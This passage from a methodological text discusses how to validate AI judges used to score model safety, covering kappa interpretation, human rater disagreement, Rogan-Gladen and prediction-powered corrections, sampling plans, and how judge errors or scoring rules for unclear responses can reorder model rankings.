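Papers often describe kappa in words, usually on a scale that runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair" (0.21–0.40), "moderate" (0.41–0.60) and "substantial" (0.61–0.80) to "almost perfect" (0.81 and above). Landis and Koch introduced this scale to keep their wording consistent while they discussed the two neurologists. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example. They gave no evidence that a judge above any of the cut-offs is good enough for a particular use.

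Other authors use different labels for the levels of agreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the scale next to a later version by the statistician Douglas Altman, which replaces "substantial" with "good" and "almost perfect" with "very good". The paper adds that the kappa an evaluator should require depends on what the ratings are for. Reese and colleagues call the agreement between their two human raters (a kappa of 0.80) "almost perfect" in one paragraph and "substantial" in another.

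The choice of statistic can also change a result's label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). The study recommends AC1. Vach and Gerke warn against applying the Landis–Koch labels to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats the warning.

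The judge's kappa of 0.82 in the invented example is "almost perfect", but its interval extends well into the "substantial" range, and on responses from a model that fails 4% of the time the kappa would be only "moderate". These labels don't show whether the judge can separate model A from model B. That depends on whether its errors are small compared with the 3-point gap between the models and whether it makes the same errors on both, and a kappa pooled over all models measures neither.

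### When people disagree

People also disagree with each other about which responses are unsafe, so a validation study should have at least two people label some of the responses independently. Their kappa measures how well the instructions define "unsafe". The evaluator should calculate it before the raters discuss their disagreements, because the labels they settle on afterwards will always match.

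Some disagreements are mistakes that a second look would fix. Others arise because the instructions don't settle the case, for example when a response refuses a request but includes a useful detail. More careful labelling won't resolve those, so the evaluator has to rewrite the definition of "unsafe" or accept that the unsafe rate depends on who labels.

The way a study combines its raters' labels can change how good the judge appears. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%. Agreement with at least one expert is a lenient standard, because whenever two experts disagree on a yes-or-no label, the judge must match one of them.

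A judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other if their errors are random, although researchers often treat agreement between people as the maximum a judge could achieve. Suppose half the responses are unsafe and two people each mislabel 10% of them, independently. They agree with each other on 82% of responses, a kappa of 0.64. A judge that made no errors would agree with each of them on 90%, a kappa of 0.80. Han and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in their accuracy data, where the judge Mixtral 8x22B had an average kappa of 0.813 with people, compared with 0.801 between pairs of the same people.

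Human labeling mistakes also distort the judge's measured error rates. If two of the four "false positives" in the invented validation set were unsafe responses that people had missed, the judge's false-positive rate would be 2 in 78, or 2.6%, instead of 5%. Rechecking the disagreements can catch such mistakes, but rechecking only those can never lower the measured agreement, and it misses any response that the judge and the people both got wrong.

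When the definition itself is unclear, a high kappa shows only that the judge matches how one group of raters reads the instructions. Another group might rank the models differently. Comparing judges with each other shows how much readings can differ. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three widely used safety classifiers on the same responses and found pairwise kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged 4.2% of the responses about cyberattacks, while LlamaGuard flagged 24.0%. The paper also reports a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92 between people and a language-model judge on 100 responses, but that judge was checking whether answers were accurate, so the result is not evidence about the harm labels.

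### What recent validation sets can support

Reese and colleagues tested judges on responses to users who show signs of psychosis. They wrote 16 messages based on published case descriptions and collected a response to each from four models. Two people without clinical training answered seven yes-or-no questions about every response, such as whether it validated a delusion, which made 448 judgements. They then discussed the answers on which they differed and agreed on a consensus. Against that consensus, kappa was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

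Kappa varied far more on single questions, from 0.34 for Kimi on its worst question to 1.00 for Gemini on whether the response failed to suggest professional help. Each figure is based on 64 responses. The standard error formula gives an interval of zero width when kappa is 1.00, just as the normal approximation does when a model never fails. Under the exact method, 64 agreements out of 64 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 5.6%. That rate would mean a kappa of about 0.89 if the two answers were equally common, and less if they weren't.

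In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) checked a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on 270 responses to harmful requests in English and Hausa. They report a false-positive rate of 3.7% (10 responses) and a false-negative rate of 9.6% (26 responses), but both are shares of all 270 responses. Their published precision and kappa imply that people called 193 responses unsafe and 77 safe. The judge therefore flagged 10 of the 77 safe responses (13%, with an interval from 7% to 22%) and missed 26 of the 193 unsafe ones (also 13%).

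*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 195 everyday conversations, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. In a random sample of 300 conversations, the judge's safety labels matched human labels in 269 (89.7%), after the team had inspected the disagreements. The paper doesn't report kappa. The judge rated 57% of conversations safe on average, and if the human labels had a similar split, kappa would be about 0.79. If 93% of the sample were labeled safe, as with the two best models, the same number of disagreements would give a kappa of only about 0.2.

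The table adds approximate 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Items | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues, Gemini | 448 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.81 |
| Reese and colleagues, Qwen | 448 | 0.68 | 0.61–0.75 |
| Reese and colleagues, Kimi | 448 | 0.56 | 0.48–0.64 |
| Reese and colleagues, Kimi's worst question | 64 | 0.34 | 0.11–0.57 |
| Said and Sani | 270 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.79 |
| *MUSE*, judge and people | 140 | 0.61 | 0.46–0.76 |
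| *MUSE*, two people | 50 | 0.56 | 0.33–0.79 |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 | 89.7% agreement | 85.7–92.6% |

The intervals for Reese and colleagues and for the two people in *MUSE*, a study by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), assume that both labels were equally common, because the papers don't publish the counts. If one label was much more common, the intervals would be wider. The psychosis intervals are also too narrow because the 448 judgements come from only 16 messages, 28 from each. If judgements about the same message had a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect would be 3.7 and Gemini's interval would run from 0.63 to 0.87. Running each judge 25 times, as the team did, adds no new messages. Both judges labelled the same responses, so to test whether Gemini is better than Qwen, an evaluator should resample whole messages and calculate the difference in kappa each time.

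In the *DailySafe* ranking, Claude Opus 5.5, which was also the judge, came first with a safety rate of 92.65%, and GPT-6 Sol came second with 92.48%. With 195 conversations and three runs, that difference is one conversation in 585, whereas the judge's labels differed from people's in about one case in ten.

### Choosing which responses to label

A random sample of responses gives unbiased estimates of both error rates, but it contains few unsafe responses when the models are mostly safe. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 unsafe responses. If 4% of responses are unsafe, people would have to label about 3,500 responses to find that many. Measuring a false-positive rate of 5% to within 2 points takes about 460 safe responses, which are much easier to collect.

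Wang and colleagues therefore chose responses by the judge's labels. *MUSE* is a platform for testing how models respond to harmful requests in text, images, audio and video, and its GPT-5.2 judge sorts responses into five levels from direct refusal to full compliance. The validation set contained 50 responses that the judge had labelled full compliance, 50 that it had labelled partial compliance and 40 others. People confirmed 29 of the 50 full compliances and rejected the other 21. Among the remaining 90 responses, they found two full compliances that the judge had missed and agreed with the judge that the other 88 weren't full compliance. These counts give the kappa of 0.61.

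People confirmed 58% of the flagged responses in the sample, which is a fair estimate for all the responses that the judge would flag, with an interval of 44% to 71%. The sample's other rates, a false-positive rate of 19% (21 in 109) and a sensitivity of 94%, are misleading because full compliance is much rarer outside the sample. After weighting each group by its true frequency, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 and an accuracy of 98%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of 1% to 2% and a sensitivity of about 80%, although the sensitivity depends on two missed responses.

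The two people who labelled 50 of the responses had a kappa of 0.56 on whether a response fully complied and 0.69 on whether it complied at all. Wang and colleagues avoid calling the judge more reliable than people on the first question, because the judge's kappa of 0.61 comes from a different sample. They use the second question as their main measure because full and partial compliance were so hard to tell apart.

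## How judge errors shift scores and reverse comparisons

The judge in the invented validation set has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it will usually overestimate or underestimate a model's unsafe rate. Statisticians call this misclassification bias. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for it. Comparing models is harder because the judge may make more errors on one model's responses than on another's.

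### From the true rate to the judged rate

A judge's flags come from two groups of responses: the unsafe ones it catches and the safe ones it flags by mistake. If *θ* is the true unsafe rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

judged rate = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*)

which is the same as

judged rate = (1 − *Sp*) + (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) × *θ*

For the invented judge, the judged rate is 5% plus 0.85 times the true rate. True rates of 4%, 10% and 30% become judged rates of 8.4%, 13.5% and 30.5%. False alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of one third. Below that, the judge overstates the rate, which makes models look less safe than they are, and the overstatement is largest for the safest models.

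The bias can be much larger with a weak judge. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested whether misleading documents lead language models into dangerous answers. Its two small judge models agreed only slightly with human labels (kappa 0.12 to 0.14) and overstated the danger rates by a factor of 2.8 to 3.7. The paper treats its rates as upper bounds and relies on comparisons that human labels also support.

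### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (judged rate + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For model D, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.05)/0.85, or 10.6%. For model A, it is (0.04 − 0.05)/0.85, or −1.2%. A true unsafe rate can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero by chance. With a specificity of 95%, a perfectly safe model would get four or fewer flags on 100 prompts 44% of the time. The judge's specificity may also be higher than 95%, since it was estimated from 80 safe responses. If the false-positive rate were 2% rather than 5%, A's corrected rate would be 2.3%.

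The corrected rate is less certain than the judged rate, because the evaluator has to estimate the two error rates as well. With *m*₁ unsafe and *m*₀ safe responses in the validation set, and *p* as the judged rate on *n* prompts,

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

The first term in the square brackets comes from the choice of prompts, the second from uncertainty about specificity and the third from uncertainty about sensitivity. D's standard error grows from about 3.5 points to 4.9, and A's nearly doubles, from 2.0 to 3.7. The prompts account for 70% of D's resulting variance, specificity for 27% and sensitivity for only 3%, because few of D's responses are unsafe. Even with unlimited prompts, D's standard error would still be about 2.7 points unless people labelled more responses.

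Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn this variance into an interval that works better on small samples. They add about two unsafe and two safe responses to the test results, as Wilson's formula does. They also add one correct and one incorrect judge label to each group in the validation set. After recalculating everything from these adjusted counts, they move the centre of the interval by

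2*z*² × [*θ* × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ − (1 − *θ*) × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀]

with *z* = 1.96, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

| Model | Judged rate | Wilson interval | Corrected rate | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1.6–9.8% | −1.2% | 0–7.5% |
| B | 7% | 3.4–13.7% | 2.4% | 0–11.9% |
| C | 9% | 4.8–16.2% | 4.7% | 0–14.8% |
| D | 14% | 8.5–22.1% | 10.6% | 0.9–22.1% |
| E | 22% | 15.0–31.1% | 20.0% | 9.6–33.5% |
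| F | 31% | 22.8–40.6% | 30.6% | 19.6–46.1% |

The evaluator can report A's rate as 0%, with an upper limit of 7.5%, but should keep the negative value when calculating differences between models. Replacing it with zero would understate the estimated gaps between A and the others.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 validation responses. The judge correctly labeled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Their interval had close to 95% coverage at every true accuracy they tried. An ordinary interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the judge's errors canceled out.

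### When the correction costs too much

Youden's *J*, defined as *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is how many points the judged rate moves when the true rate moves by one point. With the invented judge, a one-point difference in the judged rate corresponds to 1.18 points in the true rate. If sensitivity and specificity are each 60%, *J* is 0.2 and a one-point difference corresponds to five points, so the correction multiplies every chance error by five. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, *J* is zero. The judge then flags safe and unsafe responses equally often, so its labels contain no information about the true rate.

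Even with a good judge, a corrected score isn't always closer to the truth. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result from veterinary epidemiology that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Suppose D's true rate in the example is 10.6%. Its judged rate is then 3.4 points too high on average, with a standard error of 3.5 points, for a typical total error of 4.9 points. The corrected rate has the same typical error, all of it from chance. With 1,000 prompts and the same validation set, the typical errors would be 3.6 points for the judged rate and 3.0 for the corrected one. At 100 prompts, the correction mainly gives the evaluator an interval that better reflects the uncertainty.

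### Prediction-powered inference

A second method skips sensitivity and specificity and corrects the judge's average directly. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates

PPI estimate = judge's unsafe rate on the test + (people's unsafe rate − judge's unsafe rate) on the validation set

In the invented validation set, people labelled 20% of responses unsafe and the judge labelled 22%, so PPI would subtract 2 percentage points from each judged rate.

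A later version, PPI++, adds a weight *λ* that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = people's rate on the validation set + *λ* × (judge's rate on the test − judge's rate on the validation set)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Fiedler shows that a weight of 1/*J* gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate. PPI++ picks the weight with the smallest variance, which is close to

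*λ* = covariance of the human and judge labels / variance of the judge labels

when the judge has labelled far more responses than people have.

The next table gives standard errors for the invented judge when people label a random sample of 100 responses from one model and the judge labels an unlimited number.

| Method | Weight | Standard error at a true rate of 4% | Standard error at a true rate of 20% |
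|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| PPI | 1 | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.18 | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.42 or 0.79 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |

For the safer model, PPI and Rogan–Gladen both give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction improves on them only if the true unsafe rate is above about 8%. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for corrected scores to have a smaller variance than the human labels alone. However, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

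In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ has the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. In theory, PPI++ is never worse than ignoring the judge. *No Free Lunch* re-examines that claim for small samples, where the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few human labels. PPI++ fails when people find no unsafe responses in the validation set, because the estimated weight, the estimated rate and its standard error are then all zero.

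### What each method assumes

The proofs supporting PPI assume that the validation set is a random sample of the responses whose unsafe rate the evaluator wants to know. If people labelled responses from other models, or picked a larger share of unsafe ones, the judge's average error will differ. The invented judge overstates the unsafe rate by 2 points for a model with 20% unsafe responses, but by 4.4 points for a safer model with 4%. Subtracting 2 points from the safer model's judged rate of 8.4% would give 6.4%, while Rogan–Gladen would recover the true 4%.

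The Rogan–Gladen correction requires only that the judge have the same sensitivity and specificity in the validation set and the test. Lee and colleagues simulated tests with a true accuracy of 50% and validation sets with true accuracies from 25% to 75%. Their estimate stayed unbiased, but the PPI estimate did not.

Rogan–Gladen needs fewer human labels than PPI if the judge's error rates are estimated once and reused for every new model, because PPI needs human labels for each model. But if the judge's error rates differ between models, reusing them biases the comparison, and labels from each model are needed to protect against this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It builds the error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate, which chooses the true rate that best explains the labels, and can let the error rates vary between groups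 of responses.

### If the judge errs equally on every model

When sensitivity and specificity are the same for two models, the false-positive rate cancels from their difference:

judged gap = *J* × true gap

The hypothetical judge shrinks the gaps between the models' scores by 15% but doesn't change their order. Correcting every score with the same two error rates widens the gaps again but can't change the order either, so it doesn't help an evaluator who only wants a ranking.

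Uncertainty about the judge also matters less for a difference than for a single rate, because the specificity term cancels in the subtraction. This correction increases the gap between A and D from 10 points (paired 95% interval 3.5 to 16.5) to 11.8 points (3.9 to 19.7).

McNemar's test remains valid on the judge's labels in this case, because two equally safe models would have the same judged rate. But the judge's errors add disagreements unrelated to safety. Suppose two models have true rates of 4% and 7% and disagree on 5% of prompts. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 430 prompts with perfect labels and about 1,630 with the invented judge, if the judge's errors on the two models' responses are independent.

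### If it doesn't

Suppose two models both have a true unsafe rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses from each. It wrongly flags 3% of the first model's safe responses and 9% of the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses a dangerous topic at length before refusing.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught | 0.90 × 10% = 9.0% | 0.90 × 10% = 9.0% |
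| Safe responses flagged | 0.03 × 90% = 2.7% | 0.09 × 90% = 8.1% |
| Judged unsafe rate | 11.7% | 17.1% |

The judge's errors create a gap of 5.4 points between two equally safe models. With 100 prompts, random variation could easily hide this gap. With a different set of 660 prompts for each model, the difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test about 80% of the time. The first model could have a true unsafe rate of up to 16% and still rank above the second.

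If the evaluator pools the validation data and corrects both models' scores with the same 6% false-positive rate, the corrected rates are 6.8% and 13.2%, and the false gap grows to 6.4 points. Using each model's own false-positive rate gives 10% for both.

For any model, the bias in the judged rate is

false-positive rate × (1 − *θ*) − miss rate × *θ*

and the error in a comparison is the difference between the two models' biases. When unsafe responses are rare, a difference in false-positive rates carries over almost in full, while a difference in miss rates hardly counts. If the judge missed 30% of one model's unsafe responses and 10% of the other's, with both truly at 4%, the false gap would be only 0.8 points.

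A judge with high overall agreement can still reverse the order of two models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with agreement *r* on every model can guarantee the right order only for models more than 2 × (1 − *r*) apart. For the invented judge, whose agreement is 94%, that is 12 points. Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 4% and 14%. If the judge's 6% of errors are all false alarms on the first model and all misses on the second, the judged rates are 10% and 8%. This is a worst case, but the paper also reports that a real ranking of ten leading models on MMLU was badly scrambled when the correct answers were replaced with those of Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time.

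In practice, judges are more accurate on some models' responses than on others'. In *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, general-purpose Arabic models served as judges, and their accuracy against human labels varied substantially with the model that wrote the response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy in adversarial tests also depends on the tested model and the type of attack.

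A common robustness check can miss the effect of judge errors that differ between models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used a judge with a kappa of 0.80 to compare 32 models on biosecurity risks. It then randomly changed the judge's labels 10,000 times, at the error rates from its human-labelled validation set. The risk scores moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the top-risk models stayed the same. But the check applied the same error rates to all 32 models, so it couldn't show what would happen if the judge were harsher on some of them.

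### Fiedler's sign reversal

Fiedler examined the risks of shared corrections in simulations and on real data. In the simulations, one model was truly 5 points more accurate than the other, and judge quality *J* varied between the models. When *J* was 0.3 for the weaker model and 0.6 for the stronger one, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected scores. PPI++ with labels from each model kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

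The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models judged whether the written reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the final choice. The answer key supplied the true labels, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth. He used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest for testing. The shared correction took its error rates from Qwen's answers alone, as if Qwen were an older model whose answers people had already labelled.

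| Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

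Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which was enough to put Qwen, the worse model, ahead. The shared correction divided the reversed gap of −12.7 points by Qwen's *J* of 0.38, making it almost three times as large. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false certainty but were too imprecise to use because Gemma's *J* was only 0.09. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap.

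In biology, the judges' quality clearly differed between the models, so an evaluator who checked would have had a warning. In mathematics, the same check would have given no warning, because the difference in *J* was not significant for either judge. The true difference between the models was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated differences of less than 1 point. For models this close, failing to find a difference in judge quality is not enough to justify sharing a correction.

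These are accuracy tests with two small models and weak judges, so the size of the errors won't carry over to safety rankings. But the same equations apply, and the biology result shows that judge errors can reverse a comparison outside a simulation.

### Crayton's comparison of prompts

Judge errors can also differ between the conditions of an experiment. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and compared how often the models made unsupported claims under six prompt conditions. An automatic scorer combined fixed rules with a language-model judge for ambiguous cases. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the study measures disagreement between automatic raters rather than error relative to human labels.

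The scorer's F1 was 0.916 on 288 responses balanced across models and conditions. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged responses that deserved the flag. However, the scorer's false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition (1 of 38) to 33.3% in another (7 of 21). With so few responses, the differences among the six conditions' rates were not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

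The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered questions about the same invented entity under different follow-up prompts. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points by the scorer's labels, but by only 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8) by the reference labels. The scorer overstated the difference by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other contrasts had the same direction under both sets of labels.

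Crayton also tried a separate Rogan–Gladen correction for each prompt on one of those two contrasts. This reduced the scorer's estimated difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the reference labels gave 7.0. With 48 validation responses per condition, the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 points, too wide to determine the direction of the difference. An evaluator comparing models with 48 human labels per model would face similar uncertainty.

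### How many human labels, and from which models

People need to label responses from every model in the comparison. With 100 labels split evenly among six models, each model gets about 17, far too few to show whether the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. Detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 3% and 9% with 80% power takes about 240 safe responses from each model.

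People should label different models' responses to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The evaluator can then apply PPI++ to the differences between the models' scores on each prompt. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), using the judge reduces the number of prompts that people need to label by a fraction of about *R*², where *R* is the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in judge scores.

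The next table shows the rule applied to the hypothetical judge, assuming that its errors on the two models are independent and that it labels many more prompts than people do. As before, the safer model fails and the other model passes on 1% of prompts.

| True unsafe rates | Prompts to label without a judge | Prompts to label with PPI++ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 14% | 87 | 49 | 44% |
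| 4% and 9% | 212 | 143 | 33% |
| 4% and 7% | 429 | 316 | 26% |
| 4% and 6% | 778 | 604 | 22% |

Each prompt requires two human labels, one per model, so detecting a 3-point gap takes more than 600 labels even with the judge's help. The saving is smallest for close pairs, where evaluators need it most. A more accurate judge would save more, but Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can save more than half of the labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In a safety test, this limit applies when the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's unsafe rate. The invented judge makes errors on 5.2% of responses from a model with a 4% unsafe rate, so the limit applies, and it saves 36% of the labels needed to estimate that rate.

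Checking whether an old correction still works for a new model can be cheaper than making a new one. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit the correction on one system's responses, then label a small sample from each new system and test whether the average remaining error is zero. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with reference labels from GPT-5 rather than people, the correction carried over to three systems but was off by 0.31 for a fourth, deliberately unhelpful one. As the mathematics example shows, passing such a check on a small sample doesn't justify ranking two models whose scores differ by a few points.

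### How to sample the responses

A simple random sample from each model is the safest default, because both PPI and the intervals above rely on it. Collecting difficult cases helps find a judge's weaknesses but gives misleading error rates. In a sample that Crayton filled with difficult cases, 67% of the scorer's flags under the neutral prompt were correct, compared with 96% in the balanced sample.

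An evaluator who plans to use Rogan–Gladen can also choose the mix of safe and unsafe responses. Lee and colleagues derive the ratio that makes the interval shortest:

safe / unsafe = (1/*p* − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

For model D, this is about four safe responses for every unsafe one, close to the 80 safe and 20 unsafe responses in the invented validation set. For model A, it is about 17 to one. Nobody knows which responses are unsafe before labelling them, so the paper suggests starting with a pilot of about ten of each kind to get rough error rates.

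Sampling by the judge's verdict, as Wang and colleagues did, is often more efficient than simple random sampling if the evaluator weights the flagged and unflagged groups by their true shares. For a model with an unsafe rate of 4%, labelling 41 flagged and 59 unflagged responses gives a standard error of about 1.0 points, compared with 2.0 for a simple random sample of 100 without the judge and 1.6 with PPI++. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) likewise recommends first using automatic scores to organize a simple human sample, then adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

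The small standard error understates the uncertainty about how many unsafe responses the judge misses. Human labelers would find no unsafe response among the 59 unflagged ones about 77% of the time, yet that result is still compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 6.1% among unflagged responses. Showing that the judge misses few unsafe responses therefore requires people to label many unflagged ones.

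The evaluator should also fix the sampling plan in advance. If the evaluator uses early results to choose which models get more labels, ordinary PPI intervals are no longer valid. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which the choice of which models to compare next depends on earlier human preferences.

An evaluator may not need a statistical correction on a test as small as the six-model example. The judge flagged 87 of the 600 responses. People can check all 87, which removes every false positive and takes fewer labels than the validation set did. They can then look for misses by labeling a random sample of the other 513. If they label 100 and all are safe, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged responses that are unsafe extends up to about 3.6%. That is still too wide to tell whether A or B is safer,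 so an evaluator who needs to compare the safest models should have people label all of those models' responses.

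## Scoring rules and test conditions that reorder models

Competent evaluators can disagree about how to label a partial refusal or how much weight to give each hazard. These choices can change the order of the models no matter how many prompts the test has. Sampling-based rank intervals and corrections for judge error assume fixed scoring rules, so they don't include this uncertainty.

### Unclear responses

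Many benchmarks have a third label for responses that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* tested how scoring that label differently affects the ranking of 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The team used five benchmark suites: AirBench (5,694 prompts based on regulations and company policies), SALAD-Bench (21,318 prompts), HarmBench (400), Simple Safety Tests (100) and BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test with no unclear label. On the other four, each response scored 0 for harmful, 1 for safe or 0.5 for unclear. The team then recomputed the ranks with unclear responses scored 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, and with them dropped.

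The order changed substantially on AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. On HarmBench, GPT-2 Small's responses were 1% harmful, 13% refusals and 86% unclear, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B's were 13% harmful, 77% refusals and 10% unclear. The unsafe rates and approximate ranks below are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Unclear responses | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 1% (joint 1st of 26) | 13% (18th) |
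| Count as half unsafe | 44% (joint 12th) | 18% (2nd) |
| Count as unsafe | 87% (joint 22nd) | 23% (1st) |
| Dropped | 7% (about 6th) | 14% (about 8th) |

On HarmBench, "unclear" means that the model neither complied nor refused. An unclear response could reasonably count as safe for a buyer who only wants to avoid harmful output, but not for one who wants a model that recognises harmful requests.

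If one model has fewer harmful responses and more refusals than another, it ranks higher under every treatment in the table and at every level of partial credit. If one model has fewer harmful responses but also fewer refusals, the order depends on the treatment.

For 16 of the models, the team compared two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests. A model's rank range is the gap between its best and worst ranks across the treatments.

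| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear responses (GPT-4o) | 55% | 6% |
| Mean rank range (GPT-4o) | 7.44 | 0.75 |
| Mean rank range (Llama) | 4.50 | 1.19 |
| Same label from both judges | 75% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Safe from one judge, harmful from the other | 4% | 11% |

The ranks barely move on Simple Safety Tests because its short, obviously harmful prompts leave little room for unclear responses. The judges contradicted each other outright at a higher rate there than on HarmBench, but the contradictions were split almost evenly between the two directions (92 and 85), so they mostly cancel in the totals. On HarmBench, 261 of the 263 contradictions were responses that GPT-4o labelled safe and Llama labelled harmful. Llama labelled 15.6% of the HarmBench responses harmful, and GPT-4o labelled 6.8% harmful.

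These results don't fully apply to larger models. Published AirBench results for models with at least 7 billion parameters contain far fewer unclear labels. Among the 26 small models, those trained to follow instructions also had fewer than the rest. Unclear labels were more common when the text was less fluent or less related to the prompt, so the label partly measures whether a model can write a coherent answer.

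The paper proposes multiplying each model's average score by its share of clear responses. This penalty for unclear responses can favour harmful models. On HarmBench, GPT-2 Small scores 0.08 and Danube2 1.8B scores 0.21, although 51% of Danube2's responses were harmful. The paper also recommends reporting the share of unclear responses separately, which avoids this problem.

### Judges and auditors

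Changing the judge's instructions can move every model's unsafe rate without changing the order much. The ranges below come from Zhang's published rates for six models under 12 wordings of the instructions. Where two models tied, both ranks count for each model.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0–4.2% | 1–2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2–5.2% | 1–3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9–17.7% | 2–4 |
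| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8–21.9% | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9–26.6% | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3–37.5% | 6 |

DeepSeek is last every time, because a harsh wording raises most of the other rates too. Zhang measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average tau between two wordings was 0.89, so they disagreed on fewer than one of the 15 pairs on average. When the judge model varied as well, tau fell to 0.74, which corresponds to disagreement on about two pairs.

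Some rank changes are only noise from the judge model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare chatbot answers under eight sets of instructions and ran each set at least twice. Three runs with the default instructions ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Without repeat runs, an evaluator could mistake a four-place change for an effect of new instructions.

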